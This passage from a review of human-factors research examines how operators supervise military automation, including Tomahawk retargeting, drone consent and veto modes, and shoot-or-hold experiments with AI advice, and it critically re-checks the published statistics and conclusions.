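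Researchers calculate accuracy and reaction time from the computer's log. They usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task was. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, is harder to measure. Researchers can freeze the simulation and ask factual questions, such as where the second drone is heading, or ask people to rate their own awareness.

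These methods can give different results. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe an experiment in which a more informative display improved awareness as measured by the factual questions but not by the self-ratings. They suggest that the self-ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than their actual awareness. A claim that an interface "improves situation awareness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used to measure it.

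### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles

The US Navy gave the field an early practical problem when it planned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect to another target in flight. Earlier Tomahawks had needed no controller after launch. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike and wanted some of them to circle until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that reveals its position by transmitting. An operator would then have to decide quickly which missile to divert, knowing its original target might go unhit.

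Before anyone had built a full prototype of the console, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much help the operator should get, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. They gave 64 students at the University of Virginia a printed table with missiles down the side and targets along the top. The cells showed which missiles could still reach the new target and how long remained to decide. The students had about an hour and a half of training. Six others were dropped from the sample because they did poorly on a quiz. In each trial, the students heard a briefing, looked at a map on the classroom wall and circled a missile, while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch.

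Each student did this twice, once with no recommendations in the table and once with a small circle beside each candidate, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and target, and how long the missile could loiter. For half of the students, the algorithm's top recommendation was wrong because it couldn't take into account intelligence that the students had.

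Students decided significantly faster with the circles, and the effect was large (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < 0.001). On average, they were just as fast when the recommendation was wrong and conflicted with their other information. This is worrying because a person who notices such a conflict would presumably stop to think about it. The circles made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students with a wrong recommendation chose the right missile less often than students with a correct one (p = 0.024).

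The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which compares paired answers, but the correct and incorrect recommendations seem to have gone to different students. A problem with an extra piece of intelligence may also be harder. The paper doesn't compare students who got wrong advice with students who saw the same intelligence but got no advice, which would be needed to isolate automation bias. Cummings and Guerlain claim only that the results "suggest" a bias.

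They do cite an aviation experiment that made this comparison. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft in flight. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that designers use displays that only show the state of the aircraft, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

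The next Tomahawk prototype roughly followed this principle. Its software identified which missiles could reach a new target, a search that would overwhelm an operator with 128 missiles to consider, and then let the operator choose among them without recommending one. This is close to the second level of Sharkey's scale, discussed in the earlier chapters. Cummings and Guerlain chose this design partly because their test results suggested that recommendations could promote automation bias. They also reasoned that nobody yet had experience of the job, so it was safer to start with little automation and reconsider later.

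Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) examined the same division more directly in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants worked on a "sensor to shooter" problem, deciding how to engage enemy targets, sometimes with software that only organised the information and sometimes with software that recommended a decision. Reliable automation of either kind saved time. When the software was less reliable, both kinds of help did harm. In the more reliable condition, the software's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information. This is probably because people look at less of the information themselves when software has a good record, which leaves them less to check its recommendations against.

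### How many missiles or drones people managed

Simulations differ widely on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which an operator controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. In another Tomahawk simulation, US Navy personnel did significantly worse on three performance measures, and lost situation awareness, when they controlled 16 missiles. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft compared with 10 or 11. But *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites target-tracking research in which people did better with two drones than with one and found three or more difficult to manage.

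Much of this spread comes from what the operator has to do. A cruise missile on a fixed route may need one decision in half an hour, whereas a drone following a person through a town needs someone to watch its video almost continuously.

Cummings and Mitchell's own simulation, which supplied the waiting times for their capacity formula, shows where an operator's time goes. Volunteers supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air-defence sites. The drones followed a plan, and the operator changed it when threats or targets moved. The researchers built four versions of the part of the screen that helped with scheduling:

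- a table of times for each drone, with a note of what to do next
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline plus warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for shifting a strike
- the timeline plus management by exception, with 30 seconds to veto the arming or firing of each weapon.

A drone could wait because the operator was deciding what to do about it (about 82 seconds on average), was busy with another drone (35 seconds), or had not noticed a problem (264 seconds). In typical cases of this last kind, a drone circled because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area while she did nothing. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the session with seven changes of plan and 72% in the session with thirteen.

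Operators using the version with suggestions did worst in the harder session. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule by repeatedly asking for new strike times, and they failed to notice drones in trouble. Following a suggestion could remove one conflict and create another. The suggestions were intended to prevent overload but seem to have caused it, and the operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones. Operators using management by exception did better, although they also overlooked problems.

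The study had only twelve participants, three for each version of the screen, so one distracted person could have changed a group's average considerably. They were closer to the intended users than most volunteers, since nine were officers or officer cadets and nine had flown aircraft. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a strike that normally lasts hours into 30 minutes, so it's unclear how its 30-second veto would translate to an actual mission. Operators were supposed to judge whether each firing was appropriate, but the results measure how long drones waited, not how many wrong attacks operators stopped, so a console could score well even if its operators stopped none.

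### Consent compared with veto

The arrangement that saves the most time may not be the one that catches the most errors. According to Rebensky and colleagues, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) compared manual control of simulated drones with management by consent, in which the operator approves every action, and management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator steps in. They found the greatest gains with consent. Manual control didn't reduce the operator's workload, and management by exception left operators poorly informed when they needed to step in. Cummings and Mitchell found the smallest loss of capacity with management by exception. The studies seem to conflict, but drones wait longer when an operator has to approve every action, and a comparison of waiting times doesn't count the mistakes she catches.

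Rebensky and colleagues repeated the comparison with four modes and more participants. Their volunteers supervised four drones that photographed soldiers along several roads in a desert town. They had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a road without enemies for a supply convoy, but they fired no weapons. Their average age was 24, and over half had never used a drone. After training, each completed a five-minute mission in every mode, in varying order.

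In manual mode, the software found soldiers and the participant labelled them. In advice mode, the software also showed a message that a drone "thinks" the soldier is, for example, an enemy, and the participant chose a label from a menu. In consent mode, the software preselected the label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In veto mode, the software entered the label itself, and the participant could review and change it.

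In each mission the software missed two of 26 targets. In the three modes where it supplied labels, it also mislabelled two of the 24 it found. All participants knew it would be right about 90% of the time.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA index) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
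| Participants who chose a wrong road, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly higher, and workload and distress significantly lower, in the consent and veto modes than in the manual and advice modes. The differences between consent and veto were not significant. Distress was slightly higher under veto, and some participants' comments were consistent with this. One wrote, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me." Participants made only seven wrong road choices in 164 missions, too few to rank the modes on that measure.

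Accuracy was four percentage points higher and workload almost seven points lower with consent than with advice. This is surprising because participants saw the same suggestion and had to confirm every label in both modes. The modes differed only in the wording of the message and in whether participants picked the label from the menu or found it already selected. Time must be part of the explanation, because 24 finds in five minutes meant a new one every 12.5 seconds on average, while the participant was also supposed to be watching four video feeds.

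A preselected label also encourages people to accept it, which is usually the right choice when the software labels 92% of its finds correctly. If the accuracy score covers all 26 targets, the software alone would have got 22 right, or 85%, so an operator who did nothing in veto mode would have scored as well as the average participant in manual mode. The average score under veto corresponds to 23 targets, so on balance the participants corrected about one of the software's four errors. The higher scores under consent and veto may therefore come more from relying on fairly good software than from better supervision.

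The planted errors are a more direct test. Participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected in veto mode, and found fewer of the missed soldiers than in any other mode, including manual. Rebensky and colleagues consistently rank veto worst for correcting labels, but they aren't quite consistent about which mode was best. In their results, they report that uncorrected labels increased with each step of automation, which would favour advice, but in their discussion they say consent was best. Participants apparently didn't notice that they caught fewer errors in veto mode, since most said it gave them more time to watch the drones and catch mistakes.

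Rebensky and colleagues attribute the missed errors to complacency. This is plausible, but participants in veto mode also had less reason to open each picture, because the software had already moved it to a list of solved items. In consent mode, every item stayed in the urgent list until the participant dealt with it. An army that wanted the time savings of a veto could perhaps reduce the number of missed errors by keeping unreviewed targets visible, but the experiment did not test this.

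Rebensky and colleagues removed six participants whose trust ratings or number of photographs they took themselves (the study's measure of distrust) were at least two standard deviations from the average. This is a common way to clean data, but it probably made people look more careful, or at least more alike, than they were. It can also exclude people who trust the software far too much or refuse to trust it at all, and an army would want to identify those people before giving them weapons.

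The veto in this experiment was also milder than management by exception, because participants could correct the software's label at any point in the mission, with no countdown. A late correction still protected the convoy, whereas the same correction a minute after a weapon's release would be useless. The errors that participants left uncorrected under these easy conditions are therefore more worrying than the small differences in the averages. Rebensky and colleagues recommend automating detection while requiring a person's consent for identification. They add that the advice mode, which did so badly here, might suit missile strikes better, where the extra seconds it takes to choose a label could well be justified.

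### Showing the software's reasons

If operators miss errors because they can't see why the software proposes something, showing them more of its reasoning should help. In the Tomahawk task, a list of the factors behind each black circle would have made it obvious that the algorithm had not used the new intelligence. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on this kind of transparency in safety-critical work, keeping 17 of 1,575 papers. About half of the 17 used military tasks, mostly involving drones or support for ground troops.

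Eight of the experiments divided the information shown to operators into three layers. The first gives the basic plan, the second the reasons for it, and the third the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. In a base-defence task, for example, software proposes which unmanned vehicles to send towards a threat. The first layer might show the proposed boats and drones, the second that they are the fastest available, and the third that they will probably arrive in four minutes. Researchers compare people who see one layer with people who see two or three.

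The benefits of transparency depended on the person's job. When people had to accept or reject proposals, three experiments found that transparency helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones, while another found no effect. None found that the extra information increased workload. People responded faster in some experiments and slower in one. Transparency also tended to help people who supervised a machine and took over when necessary. There was no clear pattern for people who only watched, partly because few of those experiments measured performance.

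Where the information appears also seems to matter. In a series of experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators, displays that placed information about the automation's activity beside the relevant components led to faster responses and lower workload. A later experiment put information about a more autonomous, plant-wide system on separate screens, and operators became worse at noticing deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the extra screens drew attention away from the process. If the same applies to weapons, the reasons for a target label should appear on the picture of the target, and adding a separate monitor for explanations might do harm.

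This evidence is encouraging but limited. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The statistics were too uneven to combine, so the overall finding is mostly a count of how many experiments favoured each result. The review also left out technical reports and other unpublished work, where disappointing results often appear. Better judgement of proposals in the laboratory also depends on the displayed reasons being true. A fluent explanation for a wrong label could make the label more convincing, and experiments on strike approval have begun to examine this possibility.

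### Telling operators how often the software is wrong

A simpler remedy is to tell people the error rate. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with a device meant to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. The device sends a signal to whoever is in the sights. It identifies a friendly soldier with a working transponder as a friend and everyone else as "unknown". An "unknown" could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, so the right response depends on how often each occurs.

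Wang and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and told half of their 24 participants what it was. The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed than those who used the same aid but had to work out its reliability for themselves. This supports the assumption that an operator deciding whether to defer to an adviser benefits from knowing the adviser's accuracy, and it suggests that she won't reliably learn it from experience.

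Knowing the software's average reliability doesn't help operators much in deciding which labels to check. Rebensky and colleagues told all their participants that the software was about 90% reliable, but many wrong labels still got through in veto mode. Nobody can study every picture when a new one arrives every 12.5 seconds. Rebensky and colleagues propose that future experiments attach a confidence rating to each label so that operators can concentrate on the doubtful ones. This would work only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If it labelled a timber lorry a rocket launcher with 97% confidence, that label would be among the last the operator checked.

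The disclosed reliability figure also has to be accurate in the field. Experimenters can guarantee 90% because they planted the errors themselves, but an army has to rely on trial results, which may no longer apply when the season, the camouflage or the enemy's vehicles change.

### Service exercises and the question of reasons

Armed services also run simulations and tend to publish the results as press releases. In the US Air Force's DASH exercises, which began in 2025, battle managers work on simulated command problems with software from several developers. The Air Force has advertised how much faster the software generates options and how many more it produces. These figures may be accurate, but they measure the software's output. Judging the supervision would require knowing how many options were bad, how many of the bad ones the battle managers rejected, and how long they spent on each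 option. More options in less time could easily make the checking worse, for the same reason that a faster stream of alerts does.

Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, still describes the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. But the published simulations give reason to expect that operators will overlook more as interruptions increase, that recommendations, right or wrong, will speed up decisions, and that people will catch fewer errors when the software has already acted. The sizes of these effects, measured in a handful of tasks, are much less certain.

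Almost none of these studies measured whether the operator could have justified an attack. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that decision-support systems are particularly vulnerable to ethical pitfalls around automation and accountability. The usual scoring can hide this problem. If a participant glances at a preselected "enemy" label and confirms it without properly examining the picture, the simulation still records a correct identification when the label is right. After a real strike, an investigator would ask what the operator had seen that made the man a lawful target, and she could answer only that the drone had labeled him an enemy.

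An operator may check the picture, the map and the latest intelligence, approve the attack on good grounds and still be wrong because the intelligence was false. If a simulation counts only correct targets, she would score lower than a participant who clicked without looking and happened to be right. Douer and Meyer's proposed score for how reasonable a supervisor's action was would be fairer to her, but it requires a record of what she knew when she decided.

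Researchers already freeze simulations to measure situation awareness. They could collect such a record by freezing one just after an approval and asking the operator what she is about to attack, who is nearby and what would have made her refuse. Someone with targeting experience could then compare her answers with what was on the screen. This takes much longer than counting clicks, and the interruptions might make people more careful than usual, so researchers would probably have to do it on a random sample of decisions. They could also learn more from the logs than they usually do. Rebensky and colleagues' console marked every item a participant opened as "reviewed", so researchers could count how many labels stood without anyone having opened the item.

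## Shoot-or-hold experiments with AI labels and advice

An operator at a busy console can leave a wrong label uncorrected because she never opened the picture. To see what people do with machine advice when nothing else competes for their attention, two research groups reduced the task to one decision, to attack or hold fire, and had each participant make it twelve times. In California, participants changed their answer in most cases where a robot disagreed with it. In Canberra, labels on a video had no measurable effect on whether officer cadets decided correctly. In both studies the machine's advice was right only about half the time, so anyone who always followed it would have done no better than chance.

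### A remembered symbol and a robot's opinion

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that an armed drone would visit twelve destinations, some occupied by violent extremists and others by civilian allies. The briefing included pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In the scenario, enemies who survived would go on to kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing. They had to tell the two groups apart.

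A student in the first experiment sits at a table facing a wall, with a life-sized humanoid robot about two metres away. The robot explains the task and checks that she has understood. It says that it is programmed to process this kind of imagery but can make mistakes, and that the final decisions are hers. In a practice trial it agrees with her.

At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appear on the wall for 650 milliseconds each, about five seconds in all. Every photograph carries a symbol, a tick for enemies or a tilde for allies. One of the eight then reappears without its symbol and stays up for as long as the participant likes. She has to remember which symbol it had, because nothing else in the photograph showed whether the building was enemy or allied.

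The participant answers "enemy" and rates her confidence at, say, 55 out of 100. The robot replies that it saw an ally symbol. She then answers and rates her confidence again, and the robot again says whether it agrees. Finally, she either fires a missile or withdraws. If she fires, an animation shows the site exploding. She isn't told whether she was right before the next series begins.

The robot was programmed to contradict each participant in half of the trials, in a fixed order, without analysing the photographs or checking whether the participant was right.

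The first experiment had 135 students. Half faced the physical robot and half a life-size projection of it. This made no difference to how often they deferred to the robot. The second had 423 American adults, who took part online and were on average twice as old as the students.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
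| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Missile decisions reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications kept after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |

A missile decision counted as reversed if the participant's final action contradicted her first identification, as when she fired on a building she had first thought was civilian. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so being asked a second time probably didn't prompt the changes on its own.

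The online experiment also varied how human the machine seemed. When the machine disagreed with them, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications if they saw the humanoid, 68.9% if they saw a device with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1% if that device displayed its verdicts in a text box instead. The text box version is the most relevant to weapons because it is the most like targeting software, and people gave way to it nearly as often as to the other two.

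### Why participants gave way

Accuracy fell partly because participants were right more often than chance and the robot wasn't, so changing their answers to match the robot's made them less accurate on average. The size of the fall therefore mostly reflects how often people changed their minds. The fall was also measured only in the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, accuracy fell by roughly nine percentage points in the laboratory and twelve online.

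Participants kept some sense of when they were wrong. If the students were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as in the others, the laboratory figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones. The online figures are slightly inconsistent, though not enough to affect the main result. Holbrook and colleagues report that online participants also reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. Their accuracy after disagreement should therefore have stayed above 45%, unless they happened to be unusually accurate in those trials, but the published figure is 41.3%.

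Participants who rated the robots as more intelligent reversed more of their identifications and missile decisions. Ratings of the robots' intelligence were about 4 on a five-point scale. The online participants also rated the machine's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only because they wanted to conform. This is plausible, but participants gave their ratings after the last trial, and someone who had just deferred to the robot several times might rate it as intelligent to make sense of their own behaviour.

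A participant who believed that the robot was more accurate than she was had good reason to defer to it. The belief was wrong, but she had little chance of correcting it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would also have disagreed with someone who was right 72% of the time in about four trials out of twelve. Six disagreements out of twelve are only about twice as likely with a random robot as with a 90% accurate one. A participant with any prior trust in the technology could reasonably have still trusted it at the end of the session.

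Less confident participants were more likely to give way to the robot. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, while those who reversed it had started at 49. After reversing, they were no surer, at 48, but most of them still acted on the new answer. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although neither its agreement nor its disagreement carried any information.

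Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. If the coefficients in the statistical models are log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of reversing a missile decision were a little more than twice as high when participants had first identified an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to kill than to bad advice to spare, which would give civilians some protection.

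The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues accept that uncertain people tend to change their minds when anyone disagrees, but find it notable how often participants did so. They designed the task to make the decision feel grave and uncertain, not to model how the military classifies images or identifies targets in drone warfare, and they say it bears no resemblance to real threat-detection procedures. The 58% and 67% reversal rates are therefore not estimates of how often a drone crew would change its decision when an AI disagreed.

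The researchers propose making people think before they see the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. But their own participants had unlimited time and had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion. Committing first did not protect them from the robot's influence, perhaps because they had nothing left to check when it disagreed.

### A remote gun and a labelled video

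*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the labels that recognition software puts on a video change a gunner's decision to shoot. The participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The research team, mostly from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra, did the work for the Australian Army.

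Cadets first get a ten-minute briefing. They are asked to imagine they are in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, operating a remote gun to protect colleagues on foot. The area is hostile, but civilians there also carry weapons, so a weapon alone doesn't make someone an enemy. Cadets may fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers show them the Red Card, a pocket card with the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire, and warn them that the software's labels may be wrong.

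The cadet then watches twelve clips of about 20 seconds each, aiming a crosshair with a mouse. In the cabin scene, a stranger in military or civilian clothes comes out of a cabin and walks towards one of the cadet's colleagues. Near the end of the clip, the stranger produces a rifle or a camera. In the passer-by scene, a man or woman walks past a colleague and produces a gun or a phone. Clicking to shoot stops the clip, which otherwise runs to the end. After each clip, the cadet reports whether he thinks he decided correctly and whether the labels affected him.

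The cadet saw correct labels in some clips, incorrect labels in others, and no labels in others still. The researchers added the labels themselves, imitating the Australian product Athena AI, so they could control which ones were wrong. They counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone with a rifle or gun, or did not shoot someone with a camera or phone.

In the first round, in August 2024, labels had no effect on the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers suspected the video was so clear that nobody needed labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 other cadets in September. Labels again had no statistically significant effect, although with so few cadets the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

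| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 69.4% |

The rates for each type of label must cover both scenes, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present them as results from the cabin scene alone. They average to the overall rates, whereas cadets in the cabin scene were right only 61% of the time with clear video and 49% with blurred video.

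The labels came closest to having an effect in the blurred cabin scene, where cadets did somewhat better with a label than without one. Incorrect labels appeared to help them at least as much as correct ones, so the difference is unlikely to reflect trust in the labels' content.

The object the stranger carried had a much larger effect. In the researchers' model of the cabin scene, when the stranger wears military clothing and the labels are incorrect, a cadet has a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the object is a rifle and a 32% chance if it is a camera. With blurred video, the chances are 87% and 20%.

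### Whether the cadets hesitated to shoot

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. As evidence, they report that cadets with clear video decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. With blurred video, the reported figures were 86.0% and 62.8%.

This and the camera result can't both be right. Cadets should hold fire when they see a camera, but by the model's estimate they did so only about a third of the time in the clear cabin scene. The researchers also report 77.6% correct decisions overall, but half of the planned clips showed an armed person, so success rates of 96.1% and 68.9% would give about 82.5%.

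The caption of the relevant figure suggests that the decisions were instead grouped by what the participant did. If so, 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct, as were 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. This reading fits the overall rate and comes close to the model's predictions. It also reverses the conclusion about hesitation. With clear video, the cadets would have fired in about 68% of clips, shooting nearly all of the armed people and about 40% of the unarmed ones. With blurred video, they would have shot about 92% of the armed people and roughly half of the unarmed ones.

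The researchers attribute the errors with the camera to its unusual shape. They chose this camera deliberately, because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in the field. The actors' movements may have contributed, since raising a camera towards a soldier can look like taking aim. Some cadets may also have fired before the object was visible. The software recorded each click, but the researchers don't report when in the clip the cadets fired, so it's hard to tell a mistaken identification from a hasty shot.

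Two smaller claims in the paper also don't match its tables. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that changing the passer-by from a woman to a man made correct decisions less likely, but their table shows the chance of a correct decision rising from 92% to 97% with clear video. They also call the effect of clothing in the clear cabin scene significant at the 5% level, but the estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, below the 1.96 or so normally required at that level.

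These errors don't change the finding that labels made no significant difference, but they do affect how to interpret it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the scenes as generally straightforward and say the cadets could trust their own eyes. But in the blurred cabin scene, the cadets made the wrong decision just over half the time. A correct label would have helped them there, but they seem not to have used it.

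### Confidence and distrust among the cadets

Most cadets believed they had decided correctly, even when they had not. Confidence was somewhat lower after wrong decisions than after right ones, but still very high, and it hardly varied with the labels. The cadets who saw blurred video were more confident than the separate group who saw clear video, although they were less accurate. Some of their extra confidence may have come from experience, since a third of them had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the clear-video group.

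The cadets' accounts of how the labels affected them don't match their decisions very well. With clear video and correct labels, 51.8% of responses reported no effect on the decision, 29.1% a positive effect and 19.1% a negative one. With blurred video, more responses reported an effect. Of the responses about correct labels, 37.7% were positive, and of those about incorrect labels, 45.2% were negative. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that cadets relied on labels somewhat more when they could see less, though any such reliance didn't improve their decisions. They also note that cadets tended to describe a label as helpful when it confirmed what they already thought, even if the label was wrong.

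Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the software after the first mistake they noticed. They would have noticed one early. If each cadet's twelve clips were evenly divided between correct, incorrect and absent labels, four of the eight labels he saw were wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong label in the first two was 79%. The researchers recommend that future experiments set the software's reliability at about 80%, which would show whether people still stop trusting it when it makes fewer mistakes.

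When the labels were 50% accurate, ignoring them was mostly sensible rather than a case of algorithm aversion, because the cadets' own judgement was considerably more accurate over all clips. The exception was the clip with the camera, which most cadets mistook for a weapon or otherwise treated as a threat. Even these labels would have been more accurate than the cadets' own judgement on that clip, but the cadets had no way of knowing that they needed help there.

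### The pilot with live actors

The Canberra team had previously tried a more lifelike version. A UNSW poster (2023) describes a plan in which role players act out battlefield scenes that include weapons and protected symbols, while a camera on a disabled remote weapon films them. Software marks objects and actions in the picture, and a human operator elsewhere decides whether to press a firing button that does nothing. That June, the Canberra news site Riotact (2023) reported on cadets taking part in what was apparently this pilot, with the actual Athena AI software.

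Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues later wrote that the pilot suggested labels have some influence on moral decisions, but they do not say how large the influence was or whether it made decisions better or worse. Their controlled experiments did not support such an influence. Live acting is hard to repeat exactly, so one cadet may see a weapon sooner or more clearly than the next, and these differences could have produced an apparent effect of the labels. The pilot team recommended tighter controls for this reason.

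But the later experiments differed from the pilot in more than the degree of control. They replaced working software with labels that the researchers added to recorded clips, and they reused the same actors and footage so often that some cadets could hardly tell the scenes apart. The pilot's effect may have been an accident of the staging, or the recorded clips may have lacked something that made people pay attention to the labels. The pilot is weak evidence that the labels had an influence, but it is a reason not to treat the later null result as settled.

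### Why the two groups responded differently

The two studies measured different things, since the cadets never gave an answer before they saw the label, but they can be compared by how much more often people were right when the machine's advice or label was right than when it was wrong. In the laboratory at Merced, the students' second answer matched the robot's in about 79% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Because the robot was right half the time, this means the students were about 57 percentage points more accurate when it was right. For the online participants, the gap was about 65 points. For the cadets, it was less than three points with clear video, and with blurred video they did almost three points better when the labels were wrong.

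| | Merced | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence when deciding | Only in memory | On the screen, sometimes blurred |
| Time | 0.65 seconds per picture, then unlimited | Clips of about 20 seconds |
| When the advice comes | After the participant's first answer | During the clip |
| Chance of noticing bad advice | Very low | High |
| Participants | Students and online volunteers | Second- to fourth-year officer cadets |

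The most important difference is probably whether the evidence stays visible. A cadet who doubts a label can look at the stranger's hands, while a student who doubts the robot has only her memory of something she saw for two thirds of a second. This also explains why unlimited time helped the students so little, since they would have learned nothing more by studying the final picture for longer.

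In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the cadets' behaviour. People may feel more comfortable relying on their own senses than on an unfamiliar tool. Some cadets may also have decided to ignore the labels altogether because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong.

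The warning can't explain much of the contrast, because the robot at Merced also introduced itself as fallible and participants followed it anyway. A mistake that people see for themselves seems to matter more than a general warning, which fits the original experiments on algorithm aversion. The cadets saw labels that contradicted the picture, whereas the robot contradicted a memory the students weren't sure of, so they could easily conclude that the mistake was their own.

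The effect of time pressure is less clear because neither study varied the time available for the decision. Several cadets found the clips too slow and felt no urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think people in a hurry might have relied more on the labels.

Expertise may have contributed, since the cadets had training in shooting scenarios and the Merced participants were not recruited for a military background. But only nine of the 54 cadets in the clear-video round and one of the 27 in the other had ever operated a remote weapon, and the cadets shot a large share of the unarmed people. Their training may have made them more confident without making them much better at this task, and the confident participants at Merced were the ones who ignored the robot.

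For the same reason, the blurred clips were a weaker test than the researchers intended. They expected poor video to make the cadets uncertain and so more interested in the labels. The cadets became less accurate but didn't feel less sure, so the experiment didn't really test how they use a label when they are in doubt, as the students at Merced were almost all the time.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters. Researchers could separate the effects of visibility and military training fairly easily by showing cadets the object for half a second, blanking the screen and only then displaying a label. If the cadets began to follow the labels, visibility would be a better explanation than military training. Researchers could also test this explanation by making the reverse change at Merced and leaving the symbols on the screen.

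If visibility is the main cause, the same operator could overrule the software or defer to it, depending on what she can see. With live video of a vehicle labelled as a launcher, she can check for logs on its back, and may overrule the label even when it is right. If the drone has moved on and she has only the label, coordinates and a memory of a grey shape, her situation is closer to that of the students with the robot, and her approval may add very little to the software's judgement.

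## Strike-approval experiments with the public, cadets and serving soldiers

The students at Merced who deferred to the robot might have deferred just as readily to another student. To test whether people treat machine advice differently from human advice, researchers give all participants the same kind of recommendation and randomly attribute it to an algorithm or a human analyst. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any sizeable difference in their responses should come from the attribution.

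Researchers have used this design with two kinds of task. In an identification task, participants judge a target, see a recommendation and may then change their answer. In an approval task, they read about a proposed strike and decide whether to authorise it. Both tasks can show whether people prefer one source, but researchers must plant errors to test whether people catch mistakes.

### Nine thousand adults and ten aircraft

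Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

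Participants learn to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practise on five aircraft with no time limit and find out after each one whether they were right. They then complete ten test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to answer each. Part of the aircraft is obscured, and in the harder rounds one of the identifying features is completely hidden.

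After a participant answers "friendly" or "enemy", a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gives its own identification. The participant also reads that the teammate "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it is still being tested and trained. The participant then confirms or changes the answer. In about a ninth of the rounds, the participant receives no advice and the first answer stands.

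The researchers also randomised whether the advice was correct. About half of it was wrong, regardless of the source or how well tested the source was said to be.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If they rarely switched after the teammate agreed, they changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% in the robot experiments.

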